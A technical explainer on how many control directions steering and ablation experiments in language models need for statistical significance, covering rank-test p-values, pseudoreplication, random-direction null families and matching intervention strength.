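# How many control directions a steering or ablation result needs to be statistically meaningful

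## What a steering or ablation claim says and what a control direction tests

When researchers claim that a direction in a language model's activations carries a concept, their evidence is that adding or removing it changes what the model does. To support the claim, they have to compare that direction with control directions. A single one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 19 controls, provided the direction, layer and coefficient were all fixed beforehand. Stricter thresholds and searches over many layers or coefficients need more.

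The target direction is the vector the claim is about. A control direction is another vector given the same intervention, to show what happens without the claimed concept. A one-sided test counts only effects in the direction the researchers predicted, and the 5% level means they accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm.

### Directions in the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which it updates in a fixed series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers. Each layer reads from the list, computes an update, and adds it to the existing numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original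 encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

The list at one token and one layer is an activation, written h. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Small models have hundreds of dimensions and large ones have tens of thousands. Of the four models steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), three have 4,096 and one has 3,584. A direction is an arrow in this space, written v. The individual coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore tend to look for concepts in arbitrary directions, not only in single coordinates. Many hypothesize that models store concepts as directions, and steering experiments are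 often used to argue for this hypothesis one concept at a time.

To find such an arrow, many studies use contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question proposes to change the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether it consents: (A) yes, (B) no. The researchers make two copies of the prompt, one ending in "A" and one ending in "B", run the model on both, and record the activation at the letter. Then they subtract one activation from the other and average the differences over all n questions:

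v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ comes from the copy of question i that shows the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ from the copy that shows its opposite. Whatever the two copies share, such as the question's topic and wording, should cancel. The method also works without pairs, by taking the difference between the mean activations of two sets of examples. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this with 72 texts that contain a concept and 72 that do not. With paired prompts, both calculations give the same vector, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

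### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + cv

The coefficient c sets the steering strength, and a negative c reverses the direction. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues add it only at the last token (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024).

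Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v, with v of length one

The dot product h·v (the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products) measures how much of v the activation contains. If v did not have length one, the formula would subtract the wrong amount. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applies the operation at every layer and token so that no layer can put the component back.

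As a two-dimensional example, let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with c = 5 gives (5, 5), and the component along v rises from 2 to 7. Ablation gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. Steering moves every activation by the same 5 units, while ablation removes only the component an activation already had along v, which is usually very small for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Controls for steering and ablation therefore have to meet different requirements.

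### Three claims, three comparisons

"We steered the model with a sycophancy direction" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is the behavioural one, that the intervention changes what the model does. Testing it requires comparing the same model on the same prompts with and without the intervention, but no control directions. Panickssery and colleagues make this comparison on 50 questions held out from constructing the vector. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The same table shows a weaker result for sycophancy, where the average probability was 0.63 without steering and fell both with the vector added (0.60) and with it subtracted (0.56).

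A specificity claim is the stronger claim that the target direction does more than an arbitrary direction would. Comparison with the unsteered model cannot support it, because pushing a model hard in any direction may change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compared a target direction from a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, with a single random direction. At the two greatest strengths, the random direction lowered the behaviour score by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points relative to no steering. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so even a random direction met the standard for a behavioural claim. At the lower of those strengths, the probe direction's scores differed from the random direction's by +23.7 points when added and −17.8 when subtracted. This is good evidence that the probe direction beats this one random direction, but the paper acknowledges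 that how it would compare with others is unknown.

So a specificity claim needs several control directions, at a strength that matches the target's. For ablation, this test can be very easy to pass. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares each target with 10 random directions across 472 combinations of concept and model, and measures how much ablation reduces the separation between activations with and without the concept. Removing the target direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average. Removing a random direction reduced it by a fraction of about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, which is close to zero. This refutes the idea that removing any direction would have the same effect, but few people would have expected a random direction to have a comparable effect.

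Most papers aim to support a concept claim, which is that the direction works because of the concept in its label. Random directions are not enough to test this, because a fitted direction differs from a random one in many ways besides its label. It comes from real activations, on a particular kind of prompt, through a particular averaging procedure. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how much the choice of control can matter. They steered two models with task directions and scored the effect so that 1 equals the gain from copying in the activations of a correctly prompted run at the chosen layer and all later ones. In Llama the target scored 0.82 and the four comparison directions, all of the same length, scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen the target scored 0.54, above a random direction at 0.18 but below the other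 three controls, at 0.61 to 0.67. Two of those three came from the same task as the target, so their high scores don't count against the concept claim. The third was the direction for a different task, and it did at least as well as the target.

The natural controls for a concept claim are directions built from the same pairs and in the same way as the target, but after randomly swapping which member of each pair counts as positive, so that only the labels differ. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared one anti-sycophancy CAA vector with both random directions and these swapped-pair directions. None of 320 random directions matched the vector's average effect, but four of 320 swapped-pair directions did, so the vector failed at the preset 1% threshold, though it would have passed at 5%. Those four were also close in direction to the target, which makes the failure weaker evidence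 against the vector than it might seem. Still, the result shows that the same vector can pass with one kind of control and fail with another.

A direction that beats swapped-label directions may still not represent the concept it is named after. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built CAA directions from questions about social norms in which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then reassigned the letters while keeping the directions fixed. If the directions represented the norms, the effect should have followed the words to their new letters, but it mostly followed the old letters. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", steering moved the log-probability gap by 3.00 towards the original letter and by −0.33 towards the original meaning, net of the average effect of five random directions. Swapping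 labels within pairs would not have exposed this, because each swap exchanges the letter along with the meaning. On another dataset of social judgements, the effect did follow the meaning. Balancing the letters does not fully remove the problem, since Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour and still found that how well a vector steered depended on the letter.

A concept claim therefore needs a test whose expected result differs between the named concept and its rivals. One such test reassigns the answer letters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes another: a direction for Paris should raise the probability of Paris-related words relative to Tokyo-related ones, a direction for Tokyo should reverse the effect, and random directions should do neither.

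None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the direction in its ordinary computation. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical change in activation between a badly prompted and a well-prompted run. When they shrank the vectors to the length of that typical change, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Comparisons with controls at the larger size would not have revealed this drop, however many controls they used.

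### Nine controls and one target

Suppose a researcher has a target direction for sycophancy and has chosen one layer and one coefficient. Steering with the target raises the share of sycophantic answers by 14 percentage points. Steering with nine control directions, using the same layer, coefficient and prompts, changes the share by 6, −2, 3, 9, 1, −4, 5, 2 and 0 points, so the target ranks first of ten.

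The researcher tests that rank against a null hypothesis, which Stark (2016) describes as the explanation under assessment. Here, the null hypothesis is that the target's effect is one more draw from the process that produced the nine control effects. If so, the target had a one in ten chance of ranking first, like each of the controls.

This 0.10 is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that either the null hypothesis is wrong or something unlikely has happened. Although the target had a larger effect than every control, 0.10 is too large to be significant at the 5% level. A larger effect would not lower the p-value, since a target at 60 points would still rank first of ten. More controls would lower it if the target still ranked first.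 With nineteen controls, a target that ranks first has a p-value of one in twenty, or 0.05, so nineteen is the minimum for the 5% level.

The target has to count as one of the ten directions. Otherwise the p-value would be zero out of nine, which would mean that nine draws had ruled out chance entirely. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports this mistake in many published software tools.

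The step from "nothing special" to "one chance in ten" rests on exchangeability. Results are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which makes every order equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that under this condition, the share of values at least as large as the one of interest, itself included, is a valid p-value. The proof doesn't require the results to be normally distributed or independent. Independence would be hard to justify here because all ten directions act on the same model and the same prompts, and prompts on which the model's behavior is easy to change will tend to raise all ten effects together.

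The condition requires that, under the null hypothesis, only chance separates the target from its controls. The null hypothesis depends on how the researcher draws the controls. If they are random directions, the null is that the target is no better than a random direction, and rejecting that is easy and not very interesting. If they come from swapped labels, the null is that the labels made no difference. The researcher also has to treat the target and the controls equally. If the controls are run at half the target's strength, the target may come first for that reason alone. If the researcher tries the target at thirty layers, keeps the best one and runs the controls only there, the target has had thirty chances to do well and each control has had one. With nine controls, the target's chance of ranking first by luck is then higher than one in ten.

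## Deciding what is counted: directions, prompts or runs

The p-value of 0.10 in the example came from counting directions. The researcher would have tried each direction on many prompts, and perhaps sampled several answers to each prompt. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, there would be 10,000 measurements but still only nine controls, just as a single control direction tried on 1,000 prompts would still be one control.

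An example from ecology shows why. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines testing whether maple leaves decay at different rates under one metre and ten metres of water. Eight bags of leaves are left at a single spot at each depth, and after a month the difference is significant. This shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. A test of depth needs several spots at each depth, since the bags only measure the spot where they lie. Hurlbert calls the mistake pseudoreplication, and found it in 48% of the published experiments that applied statistical tests.

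In a steering experiment, directions correspond to the spots and prompts to the bags. Computer scientists make the same mistake when they simulate a million network packets in one run and report a sample size of a million. For such cases, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends reducing each independent run to one number and computing statistics on those numbers. For control directions, that means using one average effect per direction.

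### What more prompts can reduce

The measured effect of direction j, averaged over n prompts, has three parts:

Yⱼ = μ + Dⱼ + (1/n) Σ eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average effect of all directions of that kind, Dⱼ is how far direction j's mean effect departs from that average, and eᵢⱼ is how far direction j's effect on prompt i departs from that direction's mean effect. Some prompts are easier to shift than others, whichever direction is used. If every direction gets the same prompts, these differences raise or lower all the directions' effects together and don't change their ranking, so the formula omits them.

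If Dⱼ has standard deviation τ, eᵢⱼ has standard deviation σ, and the prompts are independent, then

Var(Yⱼ) = τ² + σ²/n

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points and σ is 50, which is about what σ would be if a quarter of the answers flipped, half of them each way. With 100 prompts, each term is 25 and the standard deviation of a direction's measured effect is 7.1 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 5.2 points, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 5.

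A researcher who tests one control direction on many prompts therefore knows μ + D₁ very precisely, but can't tell how much of it is μ and how much is D₁ without testing more directions. Testing ten directions on 100 prompts each takes as many measurements as testing one direction on 1,000, but the estimate of the average control effect has a standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 5.2.

### Comparing two vectors and ranking many

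Researchers often compare the target direction with one random direction using a paired test over prompts. They subtract the random direction's effect from the target's on each prompt, then check whether the average difference is large relative to its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this test for comparing two language models on the same questions, because models tend to get the same ones wrong. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

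The paired test checks whether one particular vector beats another on prompts like these, which is what someone choosing between the two needs to know. A specificity claim, though, is about whether the target stands out among control directions, and for that the paired test becomes more misleading as the number of prompts grows. Even if the "target" is just another random direction, its D will differ from the control's, and with enough prompts the test will detect the difference. The table uses the values of τ and σ from above, and assumes normal distributions and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

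| Prompts | Standard deviation of one direction's measured effect | Chance that the paired test favours a random "target" over a random control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 31% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 points | 43% |

The last column approaches 50% because one of two vectors is nearly always at least slightly better than the other. With one control, a rank test gives a p-value of 0.5 when the target vector does better than the control, however many prompts there are.

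Prompt noise doesn't invalidate the rank test, but it makes a real advantage harder to detect. The target and the controls need the same number of prompts and runs. If the researcher tries the target on 50 prompts and the controls on 1,000, the target's effect is noisier than theirs, and the target will come first by luck more often than it should. The rank also holds only for the kind of prompt tested, so the prompts should cover more than variants of a single question.

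### Random vectors in the GEMS experiment

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) steered a model with three concept vectors at once. For each concept, Deng picked the 50 tokens whose scores rose most when that vector was injected alone. Deng then injected all three vectors and counted how many of 50 prompts made those tokens more likely. The rates for the concept vectors ranged from 58% to 88% and averaged 77%. Random vectors of matched length from three seeds, put through the same procedure, gave rates from 10% to 76% and averaged 48%.

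If a vector is equally likely to raise or lower the probability on any prompt, the share of 50 sampled prompts on which it raises the probability has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Rates of 10% and 76% are much further apart than this sampling variation would produce. But the range covers 18 rates, from three seeds, two scenarios (a trolley problem and a public-relations crisis) and three groups of tokens per scenario. If some groups of tokens were easier to raise than others, the range could be wide even if the random vectors all behaved alike.

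Deng's full counts rule this out. For the "utilitarian" tokens in the trolley problem, the three seeds gave 70%, 76% and 10%, so both extremes come from the same tokens and the same scenario. Across the six combinations of scenario and tokens, the pooled standard deviation between seeds is about 20 points. Subtracting the variance due to prompts leaves about 18 points for τ, so using 5,000 prompts instead of 50 would have reduced the spread by only about 2 points. The estimate is rough because there are only three seeds and the combinations differ a lot. In two of them, the seeds agree to within 6 points, closer than prompt sampling alone would usually produce.

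Deng tests each concept vector's rate against 50%, treating the prompts as the sample, and five of the six differ significantly. One of the five is "minimalism" in the public-relations scenario, with a rate of 70% and a p-value of 0.003. On the same tokens, the random vector from one of the three seeds reached 76%. If directions are the sample instead, the concept vector ranks second of four, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Deng also counts four of the 18 random rates as significantly different from 50%. Exact binomial tests on the published counts give six, and chance would give about one.

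The concept vector ranks first in four of the six combinations. Averaged over all six, the concept vectors reach 77%, while the three seeds reach 44%, 50% and 51%. A gap that large makes a real advantage likely, but by rank alone, first of four gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three seeds. The 18 control rates don't count as 18 controls, because each seed supplies six of them.

### One random direction, many runs

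In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering with the random direction lowered the share of story events that involve a change in relationships by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points. Each figure compares 100 stories written with steering to 100 written without it. All of them answer the same prompt, "Write a long story", and the 100 in each set differ only in the sampling seed. The study matched stories by seed and checked how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences gave an average as large as the observed one. The p-values were 0.0072 and 0.0036.

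These p-values are about runs, so they make it likely that another 100 stories written with the same vector and prompt would also show a drop. They can't show whether random directions generally lower the score (a negative μ) or this one just happens to. The two strengths don't count as two controls, because they use the same vector. The study's comparison of its probe direction with the random one at these strengths gave p-values below 0.001, even after a Holm correction for multiple tests, but a rank test of the two directions on the same data would give 0.5. The paper calls the single direction "a limited perturbation control".

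Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built directions for declining ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. For the main results, they generated every response three times and plotted a band of one standard deviation across the runs. They ran the random control only once. Two more runs of the control would have shown how much its results vary when the model samples new answers, but not how much they vary between random directions.

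The number of random vectors matters more for that, and Itai and colleagues don't report it. Their notation suggests that they used a separate vector for each layer and each type of question. If so, the lack of any clear trend in the control plots is better evidence than it would be with a single reused vector, though each target at a given layer still has only one control.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a random direction moved a judged behaviour score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. The control used one seed across six combinations of conditions, so this result is reassuring only about that direction. Reusing a single random subspace across several training seeds has the same limitation.

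Gao and colleagues drew five random vectors as controls and subtracted each one's effect from the steering effect. With the original answer letters, the standardised steering effect after subtraction averaged 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five vectors, so the choice of vector hardly mattered there. But these figures are averages over several models and contrasts, and the vectors could differ more within a single model or contrast.

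### Repeated answers and related prompts

Researchers can also commit pseudoreplication one level down, by counting sampled answers as if they were separate prompts. If a model answers each of n questions K times, Miller shows that the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n

where x is a question's expected score and σᵢ² is the variance between answers to question i. More answers shrink only the second part of the numerator. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and questions spread evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

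The design effect measures how much pooling the answers would overstate the evidence. *GYROval* (2026) applies this formula from survey sampling to language model evaluation. The design effect equals 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With 50 prompts, 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 95 independent ones.

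*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem by averaging within each prompt before doing statistics. For one set of measurements, the individual judgements were no longer available, so the study based its intervals on the 52 prompts instead of the 670 generations. At a rate of 50%, the 95% interval then extends about 13 points either way, compared with 4 points if each generation were treated as independent. The wider interval is somewhat too cautious, because repeated generations add some information.

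Different prompts can also be related, such as when they are paraphrases, translations or questions about the same passage. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The simplest remedy is again to average within each group first. These corrections change confidence intervals and paired tests, but they don't change how directions rank as long as each direction's effect is still the same average over the same prompts.

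Applying the same correction with each direction as a group is unreliable for a study with few control directions, because the usual formulas for grouped data then underestimate the uncertainty. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20, a test at the nominal 5% level gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Most studies with random controls have far fewer than 11 control directions.

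### When a mixed model helps

A mixed model estimates the variation between directions and between prompts together. For the effect of direction j on prompt i, it can take the form

yᵢⱼ = μ + βtⱼ + Dⱼ + Pᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where tⱼ is 1 for the target and 0 for a control, and Pᵢ is how easily prompt i shifts under any direction. The model treats both Dⱼ and Pᵢ as random effects, meaning draws from larger populations of directions and prompts. The uncertainty in β, the target's advantage, then reflects both. Psychologists use such models when a sample of people responds to a sample of pictures or words. In those experiments, adding people raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling, which depends on the sample of pictures or words.

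For steering, a mixed model is most useful when the data are uneven, for example when the researcher tried each control on only some of the prompts. It also suits a study with several target directions, such as vectors fitted to different samples of training data, where the claim is about the method that produced them. Its estimates of τ and σ from a pilot experiment can help a researcher decide whether to add more directions or more prompts.

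With one target and every direction tried on every prompt, the mixed model adds little. Its estimate of β is the target's average effect minus the mean of the controls' averages. Getting a p-value from it usually requires assuming that the direction effects are normally distributed. It also requires estimating their spread from the controls alone, and with three controls that estimate is very unstable. The rank test needs neither the assumption nor the estimate, but with three controls its p-value can't fall below 0.25.

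## Drawing random directions and matching their strength

Drawing thousands of random directions takes almost no compute because it doesn't require running the model. But "random" can mean several things, and a target direction may stand out from one kind of random direction but not another. It may also stand out only because the controls perturb the model less strongly.

### Isotropic directions

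The simplest null family (the rule by which a study draws its controls) consists of isotropic directions, for which every orientation is equally likely. To draw one, generate d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, where d is the number of dimensions, and divide the resulting vector by its length:

v = z / ‖z‖, with z ~ N(0, I)

Drawing the components of z from a normal distribution favours no orientation, because their joint density depends only on the length of z. Numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would favour directions toward the corners of a cube.

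An isotropic direction v is almost perpendicular to any vector fixed in advance. If u is the target scaled to length one, its cosine with v is v·u. Rotating the space doesn't change the distribution of v, so we can assume u lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then v₁. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same expected value, so E[v₁²] = 1/d. The mean of v₁ is zero because v and −v are equally likely, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

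In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of draws have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, and a cosine above 0.1 occurs less than once in ten billion draws. For the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B, the formula 1/√d gives 0.0140, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.0141 across their 320 isotropic directions.

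This is why such directions usually move a behaviour score little. For a small push, the change in a score s is approximately

Δs ≈ c (v·g) = c ‖g‖ cos(v, g)

where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest. For an isotropic v, this change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of c‖g‖/√d. A target whose cosine with g is a changes the score by c‖g‖a, which is a√d of those standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of only 0.05 puts the target 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, where about one random direction in 1,500 would match it. Luo and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.15 between their anti-sycophancy vector and the gradient. By the linear formula, that is 11 standard deviations.

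Their steered runs were less lopsided. They built directions with known cosines to the gradient and applied them all at one strength. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect only 2.5-fold, from 1.70 to 4.27. The isotropic directions also averaged an effect 26.5% as large as the target's, where the linear formula predicts zero. Since v and −v are equally likely, the linear parts of their effects cancel on average, so the remainder must come from curvature, which can make a large enough step raise the score along both v and −v. But in the four models that Raj steered, isotropic controls of the same length as the target changed the score by no more than 0.004 on average, while the targets changed it by 0.08 to 0.17.

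### What a rank among isotropic directions means

A target that outperforms all 99 isotropic random directions ranks first of 100, so its p-value is 0.01. The target isn't a random orientation, because the researcher fitted it to activations. The p-value is therefore better read as an estimate of the share of all orientations that would do as well at the same strength.

The largest effect among Luo and colleagues' 320 isotropic directions was 2.78, and a direction with a cosine of only 0.07 to the gradient was enough to exceed it. A fitted vector could pick up that much alignment from the prompt format alone, so a high rank among random directions doesn't show that the concept label is responsible for the effect. A low rank is more informative, because there is little reason to call a vector specific if its effect is no larger than that of random directions.

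### Directions that resemble real activations

Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and a vector built from activations tends to inherit that pattern. Covariance-matched directions inherit it too. To draw one, collect activations h₁ to hₙ at the layer in question, subtract their mean, and add them up with random weights:

v ∝ Σ zᵢ (hᵢ − h̄), with each zᵢ drawn from N(0, 1)

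The next step is to scale v to length one. Before scaling, v is normally distributed with covariance proportional to Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, so you don't need to compute Σ. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses controls with this distribution to test whether any direction with typical activation geometry would have the same effect as the target.

These controls can lie much closer to the target than isotropic ones. The standard deviation of their cosine with the target is roughly the square root of the share of total variance that lies along the target. If that share is 4%, the standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 0.016 for isotropic directions in 4,096 dimensions. If the researcher computes the covariance from the contrasting examples that produced the target, the variance includes the difference between the two classes, so the controls will lean towards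 the target or its reverse. The researcher can avoid this by using unrelated text or by subtracting each class's mean first.

Experiments on GPT-2 show how much the choice of random direction can change a conclusion. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) on "sensitive directions" describes pushing activations towards other real activations and towards random ones with matching covariance. The output changed sooner when the push was towards real activations, which suggested that the model responds differently to real features than to noise. But each direction was the difference between the destination and the starting activation, so every push also removed part of the starting activation.

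*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) replaced these with differences between two activations unrelated to the starting one. The pushes then changed the output less, and the real and random versions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying that this problem may largely explain its result. A control direction should therefore not contain the activation it is added to, unless the target direction does too.

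Lee and Heimersheim also revisited a result about sparse autoencoders that had relied on isotropic controls. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and its error is the difference between the activation and the rewritten version. Replacing an activation with its rewritten version had changed GPT-2's output much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic direction, and the researcher who found this called the errors pathological. Covariance-matched directions generally changed the output about as much as the errors did, although the comparison varied by layer. Much of the apparent pathology arose because the model is unusually insensitive to isotropic directions.

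*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds a similar control by pairing activations from web text at random, averaging the differences and scaling the result to length one. An average of many such differences is close to a normal draw with the activations' covariance, so the two methods give nearly the same distribution. The paper calls these random-difference directions its most stringent baseline, because they differ from its concept directions only in lacking pairs matched on a concept. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the concept pairs are near-identical sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and taking their difference cancels most of what varies between random texts.

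The choice of control family made little difference to that study's main measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to single directions with its sensitivity to mixtures of two. A value of 2 means the single directions have no special status. Isotropic, random-difference and principal-component directions averaged between 2.03 and 2.05, while concept directions averaged 2.42.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, in descending order. Luo and colleagues draw controls inside the top eight:

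v = Ua / ‖Ua‖, with a ~ N(0, I)

The columns of U are the eight components, and a holds eight random numbers. This draw gives all eight components equal weight and the rest none, unlike a covariance-matched draw.

The cosines of these controls with the target show how different a fitted vector can be from an isotropic draw. If a fraction f of the target's squared length lies inside a k-dimensional subspace, the cosine between the target and a random direction in that subspace has a standard deviation of √(f/k). Luo and colleagues measured 0.338 with k = 8, so about 91% of their target's squared length lay in eight of the model's 5,120 dimensions. An isotropic direction would have about 0.16% there. Controls from the same eight dimensions are a harder test than isotropic ones because they rule out the explanation that any push along the model's dominant directions would work.

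### Directions for other concepts

A vector could also outrank all these random directions because it represents something other than the named concept. To test this, a researcher can build control vectors for unrelated concepts with the same method, prompt format and approximate number of examples. In the task-steering experiment of Shih and colleagues, a direction for a different task did at least as well as the target task's direction, which no number of isotropic controls could have revealed.

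Vectors for other behaviours tend to have some effect. Raj steered with each of seven behaviour vectors and measured the other six behaviours, at seven depths in four models, scaling each vector to one fifth the length of a typical activation. The average size of the effect was about 0.036 at the depth where it peaked and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the others. Vectors with a higher cosine to each other tended to have more effect on each other's behaviours, but the correlation was only 0.29, so vectors with a low cosine may still affect each other's behaviours.

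The main limitation is the small number of controls. Seven behaviours provide only six controls for each target, so even a target that ranks first has a p-value of 0.14. Sparse autoencoders can provide thousands of controls, because each direction in their dictionary is a candidate feature that recurs in the model's activations. Lee and Heimersheim used features that were inactive in the text they were perturbing but active elsewhere, which excludes dead dictionary entries.

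The choice of autoencoder also affects the comparison. Lee and Heimersheim found that all the feature directions they tested in GPT-2 changed the output more than isotropic directions did, but only some changed it more than covariance-matched ones. Features from autoencoders that use fewer directions per activation had larger effects. A researcher could improve the target's rank by choosing an autoencoder with weak features, so researchers should choose the autoencoder before the test and report which one they used.

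"Unrelated" also needs a definition before the test, such as a list of excluded topics or a maximum cosine with the target. The test is meant to show whether unrelated directions also move the behaviour, so excluding controls because they moved it would remove the relevant evidence. For concept pairs with no natural positive side, such as past and present tense, a coin toss can decide the direction's sign.

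| Null family | What the controls share with the target, besides strength | Rival explanation they can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Nothing | Any push of this strength works |
| Covariance-matched or random-difference | The typical pattern of variation in activations | Any push along directions in which activations commonly vary works |
| Top principal components | The few dominant directions of variation | Any push within those dominant directions works |
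| Unrelated concepts | The method of construction and, ideally, the prompt format | Any contrast put through this method works |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Being a recurring component of activations | Any recurring feature works |

None of these families keeps the target's own examples and changes only their labels, so none directly tests what the labels contribute.

### Why equal length is not equal strength

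The usual way to equalise strength is to give every control the same length and coefficient as the target. In Raj's isotropic controls, for example, each random vector has the same length as the behaviour vector it accompanies. To compare across layers, Raj also divides the length of the added vector by the average activation length at each layer, because activations differ in scale between layers and models.

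Equal length means that every control moves the activation equally far. It doesn't mean that every control changes the model's output equally, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A better measure for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with steering, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

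It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

A short derivation relates it to the steering vector. The model computes its probabilities from logits, one score per token, by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. Let δᵢ be the amount by which steering changes the logit of token i. Substituting the new probabilities into the definition gives

KL = log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ]

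where E is an average over tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. For small δ, the logarithm is approximately E[δ] + ½Var(δ). The averages cancel, leaving

KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the logit changes matter. For two equally likely tokens whose logits change by +0.5 and −0.5, the approximation gives 0.125 and the exact value is 0.120.

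To first order, the logit changes are δ = cJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) contains the rate at which each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. Write κ for the KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts. Then

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv, with F equal to the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the Fisher information matrix of the output, expressed in the coordinates of the activation. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for steering at intermediate layers. The curvature of the later layers doesn't affect the formula at this order because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, the KL divergence is at its minimum when there is no push.

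Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared the formula's predictions with measured values for 64 isotropic directions at 14 strengths, and the two agreed closely. The formula is still a local approximation, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the true divergence can be larger or smaller than it predicts.

When directions have equal lengths, c is the same for all of them, but vᵀFv still varies. It can vary widely because the model's sensitivity is concentrated in relatively few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shafran and Geva found the equivalent of about 47 sensitive directions out of 4,096. If the model responded equally to 47 dimensions and ignored the rest, an isotropic direction would have on average 1.1% of its squared length in those 47.

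At equal length, fitted difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than isotropic ones, where capacity is the square root of vᵀFv. KL divergence scales with the square of capacity, so theirs is roughly 3.6 times as large. Suppose a target of length one has vᵀFv = 0.008 and a control of the same length has 0.0022. With c = 5, the target's κ is 0.10 and the control's is about 0.03. The control would need a coefficient of about 9.5 to change the output as much as the target does. If both use a coefficient of 5, the target may rank first partly because it is the stronger intervention.

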